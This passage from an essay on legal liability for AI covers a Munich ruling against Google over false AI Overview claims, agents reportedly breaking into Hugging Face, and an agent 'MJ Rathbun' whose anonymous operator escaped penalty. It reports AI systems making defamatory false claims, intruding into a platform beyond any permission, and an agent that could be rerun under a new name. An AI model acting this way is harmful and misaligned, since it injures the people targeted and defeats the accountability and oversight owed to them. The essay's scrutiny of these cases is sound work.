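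A German court has treated the originality of AI text as a reason to hold a company liable. In May 2026 a court in Munich temporarily banned Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One summary had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries use their own words, they make claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google could not say that it was only passing on what others had written, so the court treated the false statements as Google's without needing to ask whether the system had ideas of its own.

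Laws that require intent are harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan also reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony to a Senate subcommittee after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The main American law against hacking applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If an agent breaks in and nobody meant it to, perhaps no person has committed the crime. Refusing to say that the agent intended anything would not solve this, because the company still would not have intended the break-in. Congress could change the law to punish people who recklessly release agents, whatever its members think about the minds of agents.

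We could also try to hold the agent itself to account, but punishing it would do little to protect the next maintainer. MJ Rathbun apologised, which in a person might be the start of taking responsibility. But Shambaugh points out that such an agent is easy to edit and copy, and that nobody has a way to correct its bad behaviour. MJ Rathbun's GitHub account went quiet after he asked the operator to shut the agent down. If the operator ran the same files again under another name, the agent would lose only its reputation as MJ Rathbun.

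The main obstacle in this case was the operator's anonymity, which is a separate problem from whose words the post contained. Edwards lost his job over text that ChatGPT had distorted, because his name was on the article, while the unnamed operator of MJ Rathbun suffered no penalty, as far as is publicly known. Shambaugh therefore wants laws that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners, and would require online platforms to enforce them. Even these laws would not reach every agent, because corporate liability does not cover agents that have no owner, as Lopez (2026) warns in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*.
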